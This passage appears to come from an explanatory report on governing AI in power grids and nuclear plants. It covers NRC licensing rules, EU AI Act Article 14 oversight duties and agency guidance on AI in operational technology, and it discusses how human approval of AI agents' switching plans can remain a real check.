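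The newest reactor rules depend less on AI than on whether the design needs people to keep it safe. Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors, allows a lighter form of operator licensing at plants whose safety does not rely on human action, though someone must still monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down. *GURU* notes that the NRC anticipates autonomous operation in the version of Part 57 it proposed for microreactors in 2026. It adds that, in a 2024 assessment, the NRC expected models based on physics, rather than learned ones, in roles that matter for safety. An applicant for a remotely run reactor would still have to show that the design is safe when the connection fails. The rules are still changing, and Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a further 553-page proposal from July 2026.

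### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches the question through the people who oversee the AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias;
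- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For infrastructure, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. It also sets no response time. A person could not press a stop button in time to prevent a wrong action that takes a fifth of a second, and pressing it could itself be dangerous if the system was protecting the grid. For fast functions, the oversight requirement makes sense only if the developer also limits what the system can do before anyone reacts.

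The Act classifies AI as high-risk when its maker intends it as a "safety component" in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A program that forecasts electricity prices would probably not qualify. The Act does not cover conventional relays, because people wrote all their rules. Self-driving cars come under vehicle law rather than the road traffic category.

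Voltage control is harder to classify. The introductory text describes safety components as parts that infrastructure can function without, and a grid needs voltage control to function. But a failure of voltage control can endanger people, which meets the definition of a safety component. A cautious buyer would treat such a system as high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. Control equipment can stay in service for decades, so the exemption could last a long time.

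### Advice for industrial control

Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Germany, issued more practical advice in December 2025. Their non-binding *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

The agencies ask operators to consider first whether they need AI. If they do, the agencies ask them to test it away from live equipment, keep a person responsible for decisions and be able to operate without it. The agencies advise against using large language models to make safety decisions. They also prefer designs that send data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the control network. An intruder who takes over an AI that can only receive data can't use it to open a breaker, although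 the AI may still give bad advice.

### When an AI agent proposes the change

An AI agent could go beyond giving advice by planning a series of switching actions and asking an operator to approve them. Most experience with this arrangement so far comes from computing. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that human review of agents that alter cloud systems is slow and prone to the approval fatigue described earlier.

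EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions on the morning of the Spanish blackout. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link to France, an average of one change every 25 seconds. The programs that test whether a grid could survive the next failure typically run only every five to fifteen minutes, so a person approving an agent's proposals at that rate would have no up-to-date analysis to check them against. If a proper check takes five minutes and the agent proposes one change a minute, a single reviewer can check 12 of the 60 changes proposed in an hour, and the other 48 must wait or go through unchecked.

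Approval can still be a real check if the operator approves a whole plan. The agent could submit all 24 changes together, with a simulation of the grid after each one and a voltage at which the sequence must stop. The operator would then have time to consider a single decision. A run-time monitor like those described earlier would enforce the voltage limit during the sequence.

*GURU*, a paper by the developers of the system it describes, recommends a similar division of authority. Learned models propose actions, fixed rules can block them, and validated physical models determine whether they are safe. People set the goals and limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system. Applying the system to reactors is still partly a research plan, so the case for the proposal rests more on reasoning than on experience in plants.

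The word "consequential" needs a definition that software can apply. For a grid or reactor, a reasonable list of actions to reserve for people would include:

- changing protection settings, or switching off an alarm or monitor;
- reconnecting equipment on which a crew may be working;
- choosing which customers to cut off, when there is time to choose;
- restarting a reactor after an automatic shutdown;
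- giving the agent access to more equipment.

These actions can usually wait several minutes, and a mistake in any of them could injure someone or remove the protection against later mistakes. The list includes changing the 49 Hz threshold for load shedding, but not the load shedding itself.

An operator can measure how much protection human approval provides by mixing faulty plans with sound ones in a simulator. If reviewers working at their normal pace approve one faulty plan in five, the operator can claim at most, in the safety case, that approval stops four-fifths of such faults. The operator should claim less if the reviewers knew they were being tested.
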